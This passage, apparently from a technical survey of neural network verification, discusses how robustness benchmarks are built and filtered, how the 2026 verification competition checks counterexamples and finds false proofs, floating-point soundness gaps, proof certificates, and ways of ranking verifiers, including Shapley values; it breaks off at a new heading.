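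Mistakes in this conversion greatly change the difficulty. Applying 0.00784 directly to normalized red values tests a radius of $0.00784\times0.247\approx0.0019$, less than half a brightness level, and makes the network look surprisingly robust. Reading 0.0318 as a radius on the 0-to-1 scale makes the test too hard, since that is about 8.1/255, four times the intended radius. This second mistake is easy to miss because 8/255 is a standard choice.

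If a network normalizes its input in its first layer, the property should use the 0-to-1 scale. A benchmark therefore needs to state the scale along with the radius. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark, for example, lists radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. On a 0-to-1 scale, a radius of 1 would allow every possible image, so these are presumably brightness levels, equivalent to radii from 1/255 to 15/255.

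Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a property can clip the perturbation box to these limits. For a black pixel, clipping halves the allowed range from $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$ to $[0,\varepsilon]$, which matters on MNIST because most pixels are black. Without clipping, a verifier can return a counterexample with negative brightness, which satisfies the property file but corresponds to no real image.

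### From test images to instances

Researchers usually draw test images at random, drop the ones the network misclassifies, set the perturbation radius and time limit, and decide whether to filter by difficulty.

When the property uses the true label, keeping misclassified images would give every tool counterexamples that need no perturbation. Dropping these images can shrink the sample considerably. The CNN-7 network for TinyImageNet in the 2026 competition classifies 41.21% of its test images correctly, so getting 100 usable images takes about 243 draws. A benchmark should also report how many images it dropped, because certified accuracy includes them in the denominator.

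König drew 100 images for each network and doesn't mention removing misclassified ones. If those images were kept and the properties used the true label, some of the 2,262 CIFAR-10 counterexamples are the original, unperturbed images.

Using one radius for every image is simplest, but many instances may then be trivial. König tested nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04 and chose 0.012 for the main analysis because it is close to the middle of the values common in the literature. The whole study, which König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) also published as *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year.

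Testing several radii on the same image gives less information than testing several images. A proof of robustness at radius 0.012 also covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample at 0.012 remains valid at every larger one. Nine radii and 100 images therefore give 900 instances per network but far fewer than 900 independent tests.

Another option is to give each image its own radius. The OVAL21 benchmark, built for the 2021 competition, does this with two binary searches. One finds the radius at which a standard attack begins to succeed, and the other finds the radius at which fairly simple bounds stop proving robustness. The benchmark then uses a point two thirds of the way from the smaller value to the larger:

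$$\varepsilon=\tfrac13\,\varepsilon_{\text{low}}+\tfrac23\,\varepsilon_{\text{high}} .$$

If the bounds stop proving robustness at 0.004 and the attack begins to succeed at 0.010, the radius is 0.008. Neither simple method can settle the instance at that radius, so a verifier needs a better attack, better bounds or branching.

If a network is small enough, a MIP solver can compute the exact radius at which the first counterexample appears. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr et al., 2026) uses this radius to create instances that are robust by a very small margin. For example, if the exact radius is 0.0100, the network is known to be robust at 0.0099, but a verifier needs nearly exact bounds to prove it. The method can't produce instances that are too hard for the MIP solver.

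The time limit also affects which instances count as hard. CORA's developers set a short limit of about 30 seconds to encourage fast verification. The ReluSplitter benchmark allows three times as long for its modified networks as for the originals, which offsets part of the added difficulty. If proposers choose the limit after seeing how long one tool takes, which instances count as hard depends partly on that tool's speed.

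### Three difficulty filters

Without a filter, easy instances can make up most of a benchmark. The filters in the 2026 competition differ, but all of them classify instances as easy based on the behaviour of a particular tool or method.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark contains 100 images for each of two ResNets and allows 100 seconds per instance. The dataset resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and removed the images that plain CROWN could prove robust. The team kept the instances with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to help detect unsound verifiers.

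Measurements from 2022 show how much such a filter removes. The smaller of the two networks classifies 54.57% of the test images correctly. PGD found counterexamples for 14.15% of all test images and CROWN proved 29.08% robust, leaving 11.34% undecided. CROWN therefore proved about 72% of the correctly classified images for which PGD found no counterexample.

Suppose two verifiers are run on 100 such images, and both prove the 72 that CROWN can prove. Of the remaining 28, one verifier proves 20 and the other proves 10. They score 92% and 82% on all 100 images, but 71% and 36% on the 28 left after filtering. The filter preserves their order but makes the gap look much larger. The filtered score is also a poor estimate of how often either tool would succeed on a randomly chosen image.

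This filter denies α,β-CROWN some easy points, because α,β-CROWN starts from CROWN's bounds and would have proved the removed instances. Zonotope or star-set tools might have failed on some of them, so removing them puts α,β-CROWN and other CROWN-based tools at a disadvantage. However, the networks were also trained with CROWN bounds, which probably makes them easier for the same tools to verify. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

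The vision-transformer benchmark, from the same team, has a stricter filter. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes how much each patch should influence the others. The benchmark has two small ones for CIFAR-10, tested at 1/255. The team removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily prove robust and those for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each. In 2026, no tool found a counterexample for any of the remaining 200 instances.

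The benchmark therefore measures only the ability to prove robustness, so even an excellent attack gives a tool no advantage. It also does little to guard against false proofs, as its proposers acknowledge. This matters because one entrant, ACT, reported all 200 instances as verified, while α,β-CROWN verified 123.

Removing the images on which an attack succeeds doesn't guarantee that the rest are robust. ml4acopf, a benchmark of networks for power grids, uses perturbations adjusted so that a simple PGD attack would fail, but three tools still found counterexamples for six of its 69 instances.

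The third filter, in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, selects instances by running time. Konstantin Kaulen, who also developed SuperSimple, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Of these 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, or 4.99%. Kaulen then sampled ten instances per network according to how long they had taken:

| α,β-CROWN's running time | Instances per network | Total |
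|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| Timed out | 3 | 18 |

Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original tasks, and the degree of overrepresentation varies between networks. On the wide CIFAR-10 network for radius 2/255, 14.33% of the tasks timed out, so the benchmark contains about twice as many timeouts as a random sample would. On the wide network for radius 8/255, only 1.32% timed out, so the benchmark contains about 23 times as many. The sample is useful for comparing tools on hard problems, but not for estimating certified accuracy.

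This selection puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage. If another verifier also timed out on 5% of all tasks, independently of α,β-CROWN, it would be expected to fail on only about one of the 18 instances that α,β-CROWN couldn't settle. Most of its failures would be on tasks that α,β-CROWN finished within 10 seconds, and the benchmark contains only 12 of those. Real verifiers tend to fail on similar instances, so the bias is probably smaller, but it should still favour the other verifiers. α,β-CROWN nevertheless settled the most instances, which is stronger evidence in its favour than the same lead on a random sample would be.

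The competition's average limit of 360 seconds per instance adds to the difficulty, because some tasks that originally took between 100 and 1,000 seconds would no longer finish in time on the same hardware and settings. However, the selection used α,β-CROWN's standard configuration, and the verifier's developers could choose better settings for the competition.

A fairer filter would use several verifiers with different methods and remove an instance only if all of them settle it quickly. Difficulty can also be described without relying on one tool's running time. Troxell and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks provide little information about difficulty beyond running time, and propose a profile of several measurable sources of difficulty. A researcher could use this profile to choose instances with loose bounds, for example, and test whether a new bounding method helps on them.

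### Using a simple verifier to detect easy benchmarks

A benchmark is no longer useful for ranking tools when nearly all of them get the same result. SuperSimple's developer entered the tool in the competition partly to identify such benchmarks. SuperSimple uses only PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN, and ran on a machine without a GPU. The table compares its results with the highest number of proofs and counterexamples that any entrant found.

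| Benchmark | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, most by any tool | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, most by any tool | Share settled by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 | 99.3% |
| CORA | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 | 81.7% |
| ReluSplitter | 28 | 96 | 24 | 24 | 43.3% |
| Challenging Certified Training | 0 | 27 | 11 | 11 | 18.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 139 | 35 | 39 | 17.5% |
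| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 | 16.5% |

MalBeWare, a set of malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs, is almost completely solved. SuperSimple settled 149 of the 150 instances, one more than Vibecheck, which finished second in the competition overall. A difference this small provides almost no evidence about which verifier is better.

CORA is a less obvious case. SuperSimple left 33 of the 180 instances undecided, and the best tools left 28. Almost every instance is either easy enough for the simplest method or too hard for all the entrants within the time limit. The benchmark can still show progress if a future tool settles some of the 28, but for now it barely separates the leading tools from a simple baseline.

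A benchmark that is hard for SuperSimple may still be too easy to rank the leading tools. On LinearizeNN, which tests an aircraft taxiing controller with four inputs, SuperSimple settled only 15 of 60 instances, while nine other tools settled all 60. The benchmark separates SuperSimple, which doesn't split the problem, from tools that do, but it can't rank the nine. Similarly, ACAS Xu can't rank the three tools that settled all 186 of its instances, although SuperSimple settled only 92.

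SuperSimple's results on filtered benchmarks also need careful interpretation. It proved no instances on CIFAR-100, but the proposers had already removed every instance that CROWN could prove. It could still have proved some with α-CROWN, although 100 seconds may be too short to run that method on a large ResNet without a GPU. A better check is to count the instances that some of the leading tools settle and others don't, since only those can affect the tools' ranking.

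### Why counterexamples mostly test the attack

SuperSimple's results also show that proofs distinguish tools much better than most counterexamples do. Across the six benchmarks in the table, its simple PGD attack found 258 counterexamples, or 98% of the combined maximum of 263. The tool found only 169 proofs, or 32% of the maximum of 535.

Troxell and colleagues likewise argue, more generally, that attacks often expose non-robust instances quickly, so researchers learn more about a verifier from robust instances that are hard to prove. In an extreme example from König's results, MN-BaB found counterexamples for 64 CIFAR-10 instances with max pooling in an average of 0.008 seconds, long before any bounding or branching method could affect the result. On CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, all three GPU tools settled the same 1,048 instances, all of which had counterexamples.

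When falsified instances dominate a benchmark, the total can conceal how well a tool proves properties. Four tools' results on the CORA benchmark make this clear:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 21 | 126 | 147 |
| CORA | 21 | 119 | 140 |
| NNV | 0 | 104 | 104 |
| nnenum | 21 | 1 | 22 |

SuperSimple, CORA and nnenum proved the same number of properties, but nnenum settled far fewer instances overall because it found only one counterexample. NNV proved nothing but settled almost five times as many instances as nnenum, so the totals would mislead someone who needs proofs of robustness.

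Hard-to-find counterexamples can reveal differences between tools. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 36, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one, and no tool proved any property. These networks contain sign functions, which output either −1 or 1. Their slope is zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient attack has no direction to follow. The results therefore reflect how well each tool finds counterexamples on an unusual kind of network, but they don't show how well it can prove robustness there.

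A benchmark still needs some falsified instances to detect a tool that always returns "verified". But reports should list verified and falsified counts separately, and proposers who want to compare proofs can reduce the radius when most instances have counterexamples. At a smaller radius, some of the 127 instances that CORA falsified would become robust, and the verifiers would have to prove their robustness.

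## Checking that the verifiers' answers are correct

Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running it through the network, but a verifier that reports "verified" usually supplies nothing to check. Further testing can refute that result if it finds a counterexample, but no number of test runs can confirm it.

Agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the verifiers share code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, so a bug in it could make both produce the same false proof.

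For most benchmarks, nobody knows the true answers. Ladner and colleagues explain that when tools disagree, the competition puts the burden of proof on the tool that reports a counterexample. If no tool produces a valid one, the claimed proof stands. A program that printed "unsat" for every instance would therefore lose points only where another tool had found a counterexample. Troxell and colleagues object that this scoring assumes verifiers are sound, even though researchers have found bugs in several of them.

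### How the competition checks a counterexample

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which has a limited number of digits, so they round after each operation. A verifier on a GPU and a reference program on a CPU can therefore compute slightly different outputs for the same input. Earlier editions of the competition allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the property's limits by up to a small fixed amount.

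That tolerance changes the problem being checked, so a checker can accept both a proof of a property and a counterexample to it. For example, on inputs from −1 to 0, the two-neuron network from the section on methods, $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, has a largest output of 0.5, at $x=0$. The property $f<0.50005$ is therefore true, and a verifier can prove it. If the checker tolerates errors of 0.0001, it would also accept a counterexample from another tool at $x=0.0001$, which lies just outside the allowed range and gives $f=0.5001$.

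In 2026 the organizers replaced this rule with a stricter procedure:

1. They ignore the output that the tool reports and keep only its input.
2. They compare that input with the original limits, with no tolerance.
3. They run the network on it in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, a standard program for running ONNX files, on a CPU.
4. If the output meets the original conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct. If it misses them by at most 0.0001, it goes into a separate class, "correct with tolerance".

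A counterexample in the separate class earns full points, but the organizers can't use it to penalize a tool that reported a proof. In the example, they would now reject $x=0.0001$. They would put $x=0$ in the separate class, because its output of 0.5 misses 0.50005 by only 0.00005. The proof and the failed counterexample would still both earn points, but the tool that reported the proof would no longer risk a penalty.

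The 2026 results appear to contain such a case. One extended benchmark has 50 properties of an adaptive cruise control system. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, which cover all 50. Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples, so each must have at least one that contradicts a proof by α,β-CROWN. None of the three received a penalty. The tolerance class is the most likely explanation.

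Hardware can also change whether a counterexample is valid. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs broke a property on one machine but not on another. The 2025 organizers therefore computed the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a small tolerance. The two rankings differed only in the order of the fifth and sixth tools, which Kaulen and colleagues identify as NNV (fifth in the main ranking) and nnenum.

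Fixing the software version makes the 2026 checks repeatable, but it doesn't determine which machine's answer is right. The organizers also ran each check on the type of machine the team had chosen, so they may have checked different teams' counterexamples on different processors.

### Benchmarks with known answers

A benchmark whose true answers are known can reveal errors without relying on a rival tool. SAT ReLU, which Edoardo Manino built for this purpose, contains 50 logic formulas that some assignment satisfies and 50 that none does. Each formula becomes a network with one input per variable and two outputs. With $v$ variables and $c$ clauses, the hidden layer has $c+2v$ neurons. One way to build the outputs from that many neurons is

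$$y_1=1-\sum_{\text{clauses}}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\big),\qquad y_2=\sum_i\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-0.5)\big).$$

With $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ as in the NP-completeness proof, the first output, $y_1$, reaches 1 only if the entries in every clause add up to at least 1. The second output, $y_2$, is 0 if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. A counterexample must have $y_1\ge 1$ and $y_2\le 0$, so one exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

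A small example is the formula "$x_1$ or $x_2$ is true, but not both", with two entries per clause. The input (1, 0) gives $y_1=1$ and $y_2=0$, so it is a valid counterexample. The input (0.5, 0.5) also gives $y_1=1$, but it is not a counterexample because $y_2=1$. The input (0.99999, 0.00001) gives $y_2=0.00002$, which fails the exact test but is within the competition's tolerance. The benchmark is a severe test of how a tool handles rounding and strict inequalities, because its counterexamples are isolated points that only just meet the conditions.

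Four tools settled all 100 instances correctly in 2026: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright. But the networks have only one hidden layer and no convolutions, so the benchmark leaves much of a verifier's code untested.

SoundnessBench, with its planted counterexamples, targets false proofs more directly. A network with three ReLU neurons shows how a counterexample can hide:

$$s(x)=1000\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.299)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.301)\big).$$

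This function is 0 everywhere except for a narrow spike that reaches 1 at $x=0.3$. If $x$ ranges from −1 to 1, a random starting point has a 0.1% chance of landing on the spike. The slope is zero at any other starting point, so PGD doesn't move. A sound verifier can't prove $s<0.5$, but an unsound one might wrongly verify it, and a failed attack would seem to support that result.

The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks. SuperSimple's basic PGD attack found no counterexamples, so the planted ones evade basic PGD, as intended. α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. Five tools each proved 14 properties, which suggests that about 14 of the 60 are true.

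The competition has not yet made full use of either benchmark. Ladner and colleagues suggest using known answers as ground truth in future editions. In 2026, a tool therefore seems to have lost points for a false proof on SoundnessBench only if a rival tool found the planted counterexample.

Troxell and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, released in May 2026, generates instances that are robust by mathematical construction. One of its constructions uses pairs of neurons with the same input $s$ but different biases $b>c$. The output for the true class is

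$$f_y=\Gamma+\text{average of }\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(s+b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s+c)\big),$$

and every other class has output 0. Since ReLU never decreases, each difference is at least 0, so the margin is at least $\Gamma$ for every possible input.

With $b=0.5$, $c=-0.5$ and $s$ between −1 and 1, the difference is the two-neuron network again. Interval bounds only show that it is at least −0.5. The best linear bounds raise this to only −0.125 because they treat the two neurons separately. Without splitting, these linear bounds can prove robustness for $\Gamma=0.2$ but not for $\Gamma=0.1$, although the instance is still robust. Reducing $\Gamma$ therefore makes an instance harder to verify without changing its label.

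Other constructions make different parts of the task difficult:

- One makes the network constant over the entire box and then adds a downstream network of any size, which tests how well a tool copes with scale.
- Another pairs neurons with inputs such as $z+0.1$ and $-z+0.1$. These add up to 0.2, so at least one neuron in each pair is always active, but a verifier that bounds them separately can't tell.
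- A third uses a margin that is smallest at a corner of the box. With ten relevant inputs, evaluating 1,024 corners proves robustness, while many neurons switch state near the centre and loosen the usual bounds.
- A convolutional version shrinks any perturbation at every layer. If each of ten layers halves it, a change of 0.1 ends up as about 0.0001.

There are also constructions for attention layers and polynomial networks. Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers and found one implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances. The instances that caused trouble differed between verifiers, so a developer can use the results to decide whether to improve the bounds, the search or the arithmetic.

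These constructions produce robust instances, so the only wrong answer a tool can give on them is a false counterexample. A program that always printed "verified" would get a perfect score. A test of soundness therefore also needs instances with counterexamples, such as those in SoundnessBench.

### The incorrect results of 2026

The competition recorded 1,135 incorrect results in the regular track, a total that combines missing counterexamples, invalid counterexamples and false proofs. An invalid counterexample is easy to detect. Only a false proof shows that a verifier is unsound in the sense used here, and it could lead someone to rely on an unsafe network.

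The counts for each benchmark can separate some of these errors. If another tool has proved the property, the error must be a bad counterexample, assuming the proof is right. If a valid counterexample exists, the tool at fault either reported a false proof or submitted a bad counterexample.

| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks | Mostly invalid counterexamples |
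| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench | Unclear |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere | Unclear |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | Unclear |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu | 3 invalid counterexamples, 7 unclear |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation | Probably false "unsat" answers |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | Unclear |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | Unclear |

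Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no recorded errors.

Agate accounts for 84% of the errors. Its developer blames a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which would mean that most of these errors don't affect Agate's soundness. The bug may not explain all of them, though. Agate has 15 errors on the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf, and at least eight of them concern properties that α,β-CROWN proved. If those proofs are correct, Agate had no valid counterexample to write out for those properties.

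NeuralSAT's errors are more worrying because many could be false proofs. safeNLP contains 1,080 properties of small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. NeuralSAT received credit for 390 proofs, so at most 28 of its 86 errors can concern true properties. At least 58 errors concern properties with a valid counterexample, and any of these errors could be a false proof. The organizers have published the raw result files, which should show what NeuralSAT answered in each case.

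On SoundnessBench, the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 14 properties, found 45 valid counterexamples and gave one incorrect answer, which is similarly ambiguous. If that answer was a false proof, it would be enough to show that the implementation is unsound, even though α,β-CROWN earned credit for 3,164 answers in the regular track.

A low error count is weak evidence of soundness. None of SobolBox's "unsat" answers is a proof, yet the competition credited 204 of them and recorded only two errors of any kind for the tool. When a property is true, an unsound method that answers "unsat" is correct even though it hasn't proved the property, and the competition's check can't detect the missing proof.

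### ACT and the vision transformers

The most striking unresolved result in 2026 is that ACT reported all 200 instances of the vision-transformer benchmark as verified. α,β-CROWN verified 123, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. Up to 77 of ACT's results are therefore unconfirmed by any other verifier.

Those claims are hard to test with counterexamples because the benchmark excludes images that a strong attack can break. Agreement with the other tools' 123 or more proofs doesn't support ACT's method either, because a program that always printed "verified" would also match all of them.

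ACT's answers may well be right. Marro and Lombardi found that strong attacks produce counterexamples almost as close to the original image as the nearest one, so most images that survive such an attack are probably robust. But a correct answer can have an invalid proof, and only the proof matters when comparing verifiers.

Results on other benchmarks give some reason for doubt. ACT proved 35 properties on CIFAR-100, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and 2 on CORA, compared with 25. It came much closer to α,β-CROWN on ReluSplitter, with 90 proofs to 96.

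The distribution-shift benchmark is more suggestive. It contains 72 properties of a digit classifier that takes images distorted by a second network. ACT proved all 64 true properties, found a counterexample to one of the eight false ones and gave incorrect answers on the other seven. A tool would get the same counts if it reported "verified" whenever its attack failed, or if it returned invalid counterexamples for those seven. The networks in both benchmarks contain smooth functions, sigmoid in one and softmax in the other, so a mistake in how ACT bounds such functions could explain both results, but this is only a hypothesis.

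One way to test ACT's bounds is to run many sample inputs through the networks and check whether every neuron's value lies within the range ACT computed for it. A single value outside its range would show that the bounds are wrong. ACT's developers say their tool already includes such a check, but passing it would not prove the bounds correct, since the samples could miss an error. A second test is to run ACT on vision transformers with planted counterexamples. The benchmark's proposers point to earlier work on soundness that includes such models. Neither test seems to have settled whether the bounds are correct, and ACT still has credit for all 200 proofs in the final results.

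### When a correct proof fails on the deployed network

A correct proof may not apply to the deployed network, because verifiers analyse a theoretical network with exact real-number arithmetic, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for the theoretical network but unsound for the deployed one.

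The main difficulty is that the order of operations affects the result. Single-precision numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$. This gives

$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}=0,\qquad (2^{24}-2^{24})+1=1 .$$

Both are 1 in exact arithmetic and in double precision, but double precision has the same problem with larger numbers. Parallel hardware can change the order of additions from one run to the next, so the same network may give different outputs for the same input.

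An attacker can exploit this. In a simplified example, one neuron computes the first sum, $g$, and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1000g)$, where $h$ is a harmful signal between 0 and 1000. In exact arithmetic $g=1$, so the second neuron always outputs 0 and a verifier can correctly prove the network safe. On a machine where $g=0$, the harmful signal passes through. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of operations in their environment and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

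Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it would still analyse the theoretical network. Interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards can contain the deployed network's output, but only if the verifier knows which order of operations gives the extreme values. Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution, since its rounding error has a known limit.

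Such drastic failures require someone to build the network maliciously. For ordinary networks, rounding differences are usually small, so a label that holds in exact arithmetic is most likely to fail in deployment on benchmarks where the margin is close to zero. A proof that the margin is at least 0.1 is much more reassuring than a proof that it is at least 0.000001, but competition results list both only as "unsat".

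Rounding errors inside the verifier can also make its answers wrong. Szász and colleagues cite earlier work that exploited numerical errors in a MIP solver to make a verifier return wrong answers. Bound propagation can avoid this by rounding every bound in the safe direction, but not every implementation does so. For example, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only on CPUs. PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU in the 2026 competition, so that guarantee may not cover all its results.

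### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could instead supply a certificate, a record of its proof that a simpler program can check. For the two-neuron network and the property $f<1.1$, the earlier split on neuron 1 gives a very short certificate. It uses slope 1 for neuron 2 if neuron 1 is active, which gives $f\le 1$, and slope 0 otherwise, which gives $f\le 0$.

The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every input, that both slopes lie between 0 and 1, and that the arithmetic is right. How the verifier chose the split and the slopes doesn't matter, because any slope in that range gives a valid bound, as does any non-negative multiplier in β-CROWN. A bug in the search can therefore make a certificate useless, but it can't make a correct checker accept a false proof. Users then have to trust only the checker, which can be much smaller than the verifier and can use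 exact arithmetic. The result would still apply only to the theoretical network.

The main cost is the number of cases. On one small CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN needed an average of about 208,000 branches per property, even with its better splitting rule. If a certificate stored 1,000 four-byte numbers for each branch, it would take up

$$208{,}000\times 1{,}000\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 0.83\ \text{GB}$$

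for a single property. The checker would also have to confirm the ranges of the hidden neurons, since the linear bounds depend on them. It could skip the search and the repeated gradient steps, but exact arithmetic is far slower than the GPU arithmetic that lets β-CROWN process a branch in less than half a millisecond. At a tenth of a second per branch, checking this one certificate would take almost six hours. These are rough estimates, and compression or a better proof could reduce them considerably.

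Some true properties probably have only very long proofs, whichever verifier produces them. Proving that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete, so if every true property had a short certificate that a computer could check quickly, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt.

Developers of both Marabou and NeuralSAT have worked on generating proofs. The competition did not require proofs in 2026, so its results don't measure how much overhead they would add across different tools. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal.

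## Turning results into a ranking

After checking the answers, researchers have one outcome and one running time for each verifier on each instance. To rank the verifiers, they reduce each one's results to a single number, and different ways of doing this can give different orders. In VNN-COMP 2026, for example, third-placed PyRAT settled more instances than fourth-placed NeuralSAT (2,679 to 2,637), but NeuralSAT proved more properties (1,639 to 1,586), according to Ladner and colleagues.

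### Counting solved instances

The simplest measure is the number of instances a verifier settles correctly. It gives every instance the same weight, so large benchmarks dominate. The 24 regular benchmarks of 2026 have 3,373 instances, and safeNLP accounts for 1,080 of them, or 32%. PyRAT's lead of 42 instances over NeuralSAT comes entirely from safeNLP. On the other 23 benchmarks, NeuralSAT settled 42 more.

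Certified accuracy can make large differences between verifiers look small, because it is a percentage of all test images. On the CNN-7 network trained for a radius of 8/255, α,β-CROWN certified 35.49% of the images and timed out on 1.34%, so a perfect verifier couldn't exceed 36.83%. Another verifier that reached 36% would have certified more than a third of the images that α,β-CROWN left undecided.

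### Running times and cactus plots

A mean running time has to include the instances that a tool didn't solve. If $u$ of $n$ instances remain unsolved and each counts as the full time limit $T$, the mean is

$$\bar t=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{\text{solved}} t_i+u\,T\Big).$$

König used this rule with a limit of 3,600 seconds, averaging over the instances that at least one tool of the same hardware type could solve. For CPU tools and ReLU networks trained on MNIST, there were 1,913 such instances. Neurify solved 871 of them and had a mean of 1,964 seconds. The other 1,042 contribute

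$$\frac{1042\times 3600}{1913}\approx 1{,}961\ \text{seconds}$$

to that mean, which leaves about 7 seconds for each instance that Neurify solved. VeriNet's mean was only 263 seconds, but the same calculation gives about 52 seconds per solved instance. Neurify was therefore quick when it worked, and many of its failures were errors in reading the network. With a long time limit, the mean mostly measures how many instances a tool failed to solve. Comparing times only on instances that both tools solved avoids this problem but leaves out the hardest instances.

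A cactus plot shows results for every time limit. To draw one, a researcher sorts each tool's solved instances from fastest to slowest and plots the running time against the position in that list. The tool whose curve extends further to the right solved more instances. If two curves cross, the ranking depends on the time limit. König plotted the same information with the axes swapped, and two curves crossed on MNIST. MN-BaB solved more instances at short running times, but α,β-CROWN had solved more by the 77-second mark.

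Because each curve has its own order, the hundredth points on two curves usually represent different instances. Two tools could even have identical curves without solving any of the same instances. Pooling benchmarks adds another problem, because the benchmarks with the most instances largely determine the curves. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows all the 2022 benchmarks in one such plot.

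### Marginal contribution and the Shapley value

Someone who can run several verifiers wants to know what each one adds to the others. Let $s(V)$ be the number of instances that at least one verifier in the set $V$ solves. The marginal contribution of a verifier $v$ is the number of instances that would be lost without it:

$$MC_v(V)=s(V)-s(V\setminus\{v\}).$$

Suppose verifier A solves instances 1 to 7, B solves 1 to 6, and C solves 1, 8 and 9. Together they solve nine. Without A they would solve eight, without B still nine, and without C seven. The marginal contributions are therefore 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, although C solves the fewest instances.

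B gets no credit because A solves everything that B solves. If A had not taken part, B's marginal contribution would be 5. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, give the extreme case: if two identical copies of an important solver take part, neither has any marginal contribution. They proposed using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint reward fairly. It assumes that the verifiers join one at a time, and averages what $v$ adds over all $n!$ possible orders:

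$$\phi_v=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(s(P_{\pi,v}\cup\{v\})-s(P_{\pi,v})\Big),$$

where $P_{\pi,v}$ is the set of verifiers that join before $v$ in the order $\pi$. Three verifiers can join in six orders:

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 5 | 3 |
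| Average (Shapley value) | 3.83 | 2.83 | 2.33 |

The calculation is simpler when the score is a count of solved instances. If $k$ verifiers solve an instance, each is equally likely to join first and get the credit, so each receives $1/k$. A solves instance 1 along with two other verifiers, instances 2 to 6 along with only B, and instance 7 alone, so it receives $\tfrac13+\tfrac52+1\approx3.83$.

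Fréchette and colleagues point out that the Shapley value is the only measure with these four properties: the credits add up to the total solved, a solver that never adds anything gets zero, interchangeable solvers get equal credit, and if two performance measures are added together, each solver's credit is the sum of its credits under the two. They applied it to competitions for solvers of logic formulas. In one track of the 2014 competition, SparrowToRiss had the highest Shapley value, although it solved two fewer instances than the leader and no instance that every other solver missed. It did solve many instances that most of its rivals did not.

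The Shapley value still depends on which verifiers take part. If an exact copy of A is added to the example, the values become 2.42 for A, 1.92 for B and 2.25 for C, so C overtakes B although neither has changed. Similar bound-propagation tools likewise lower each other's credit when several enter a competition.

Both measures also assume that every answer is correct. ACT's unconfirmed proofs on the vision-transformer benchmark would all count towards its marginal contribution, so a verifier gets more credit for an undetected false proof than for a correct one that other verifiers also found.

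*A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (2022) takes a more direct approach. It starts by finding the smallest sets of solvers that achieve the best possible joint performance. In the example, that set is A and C. This is the most useful answer for someone choosing which tools to install, but running two tools takes more compute than running one.

### How the competition computes its score

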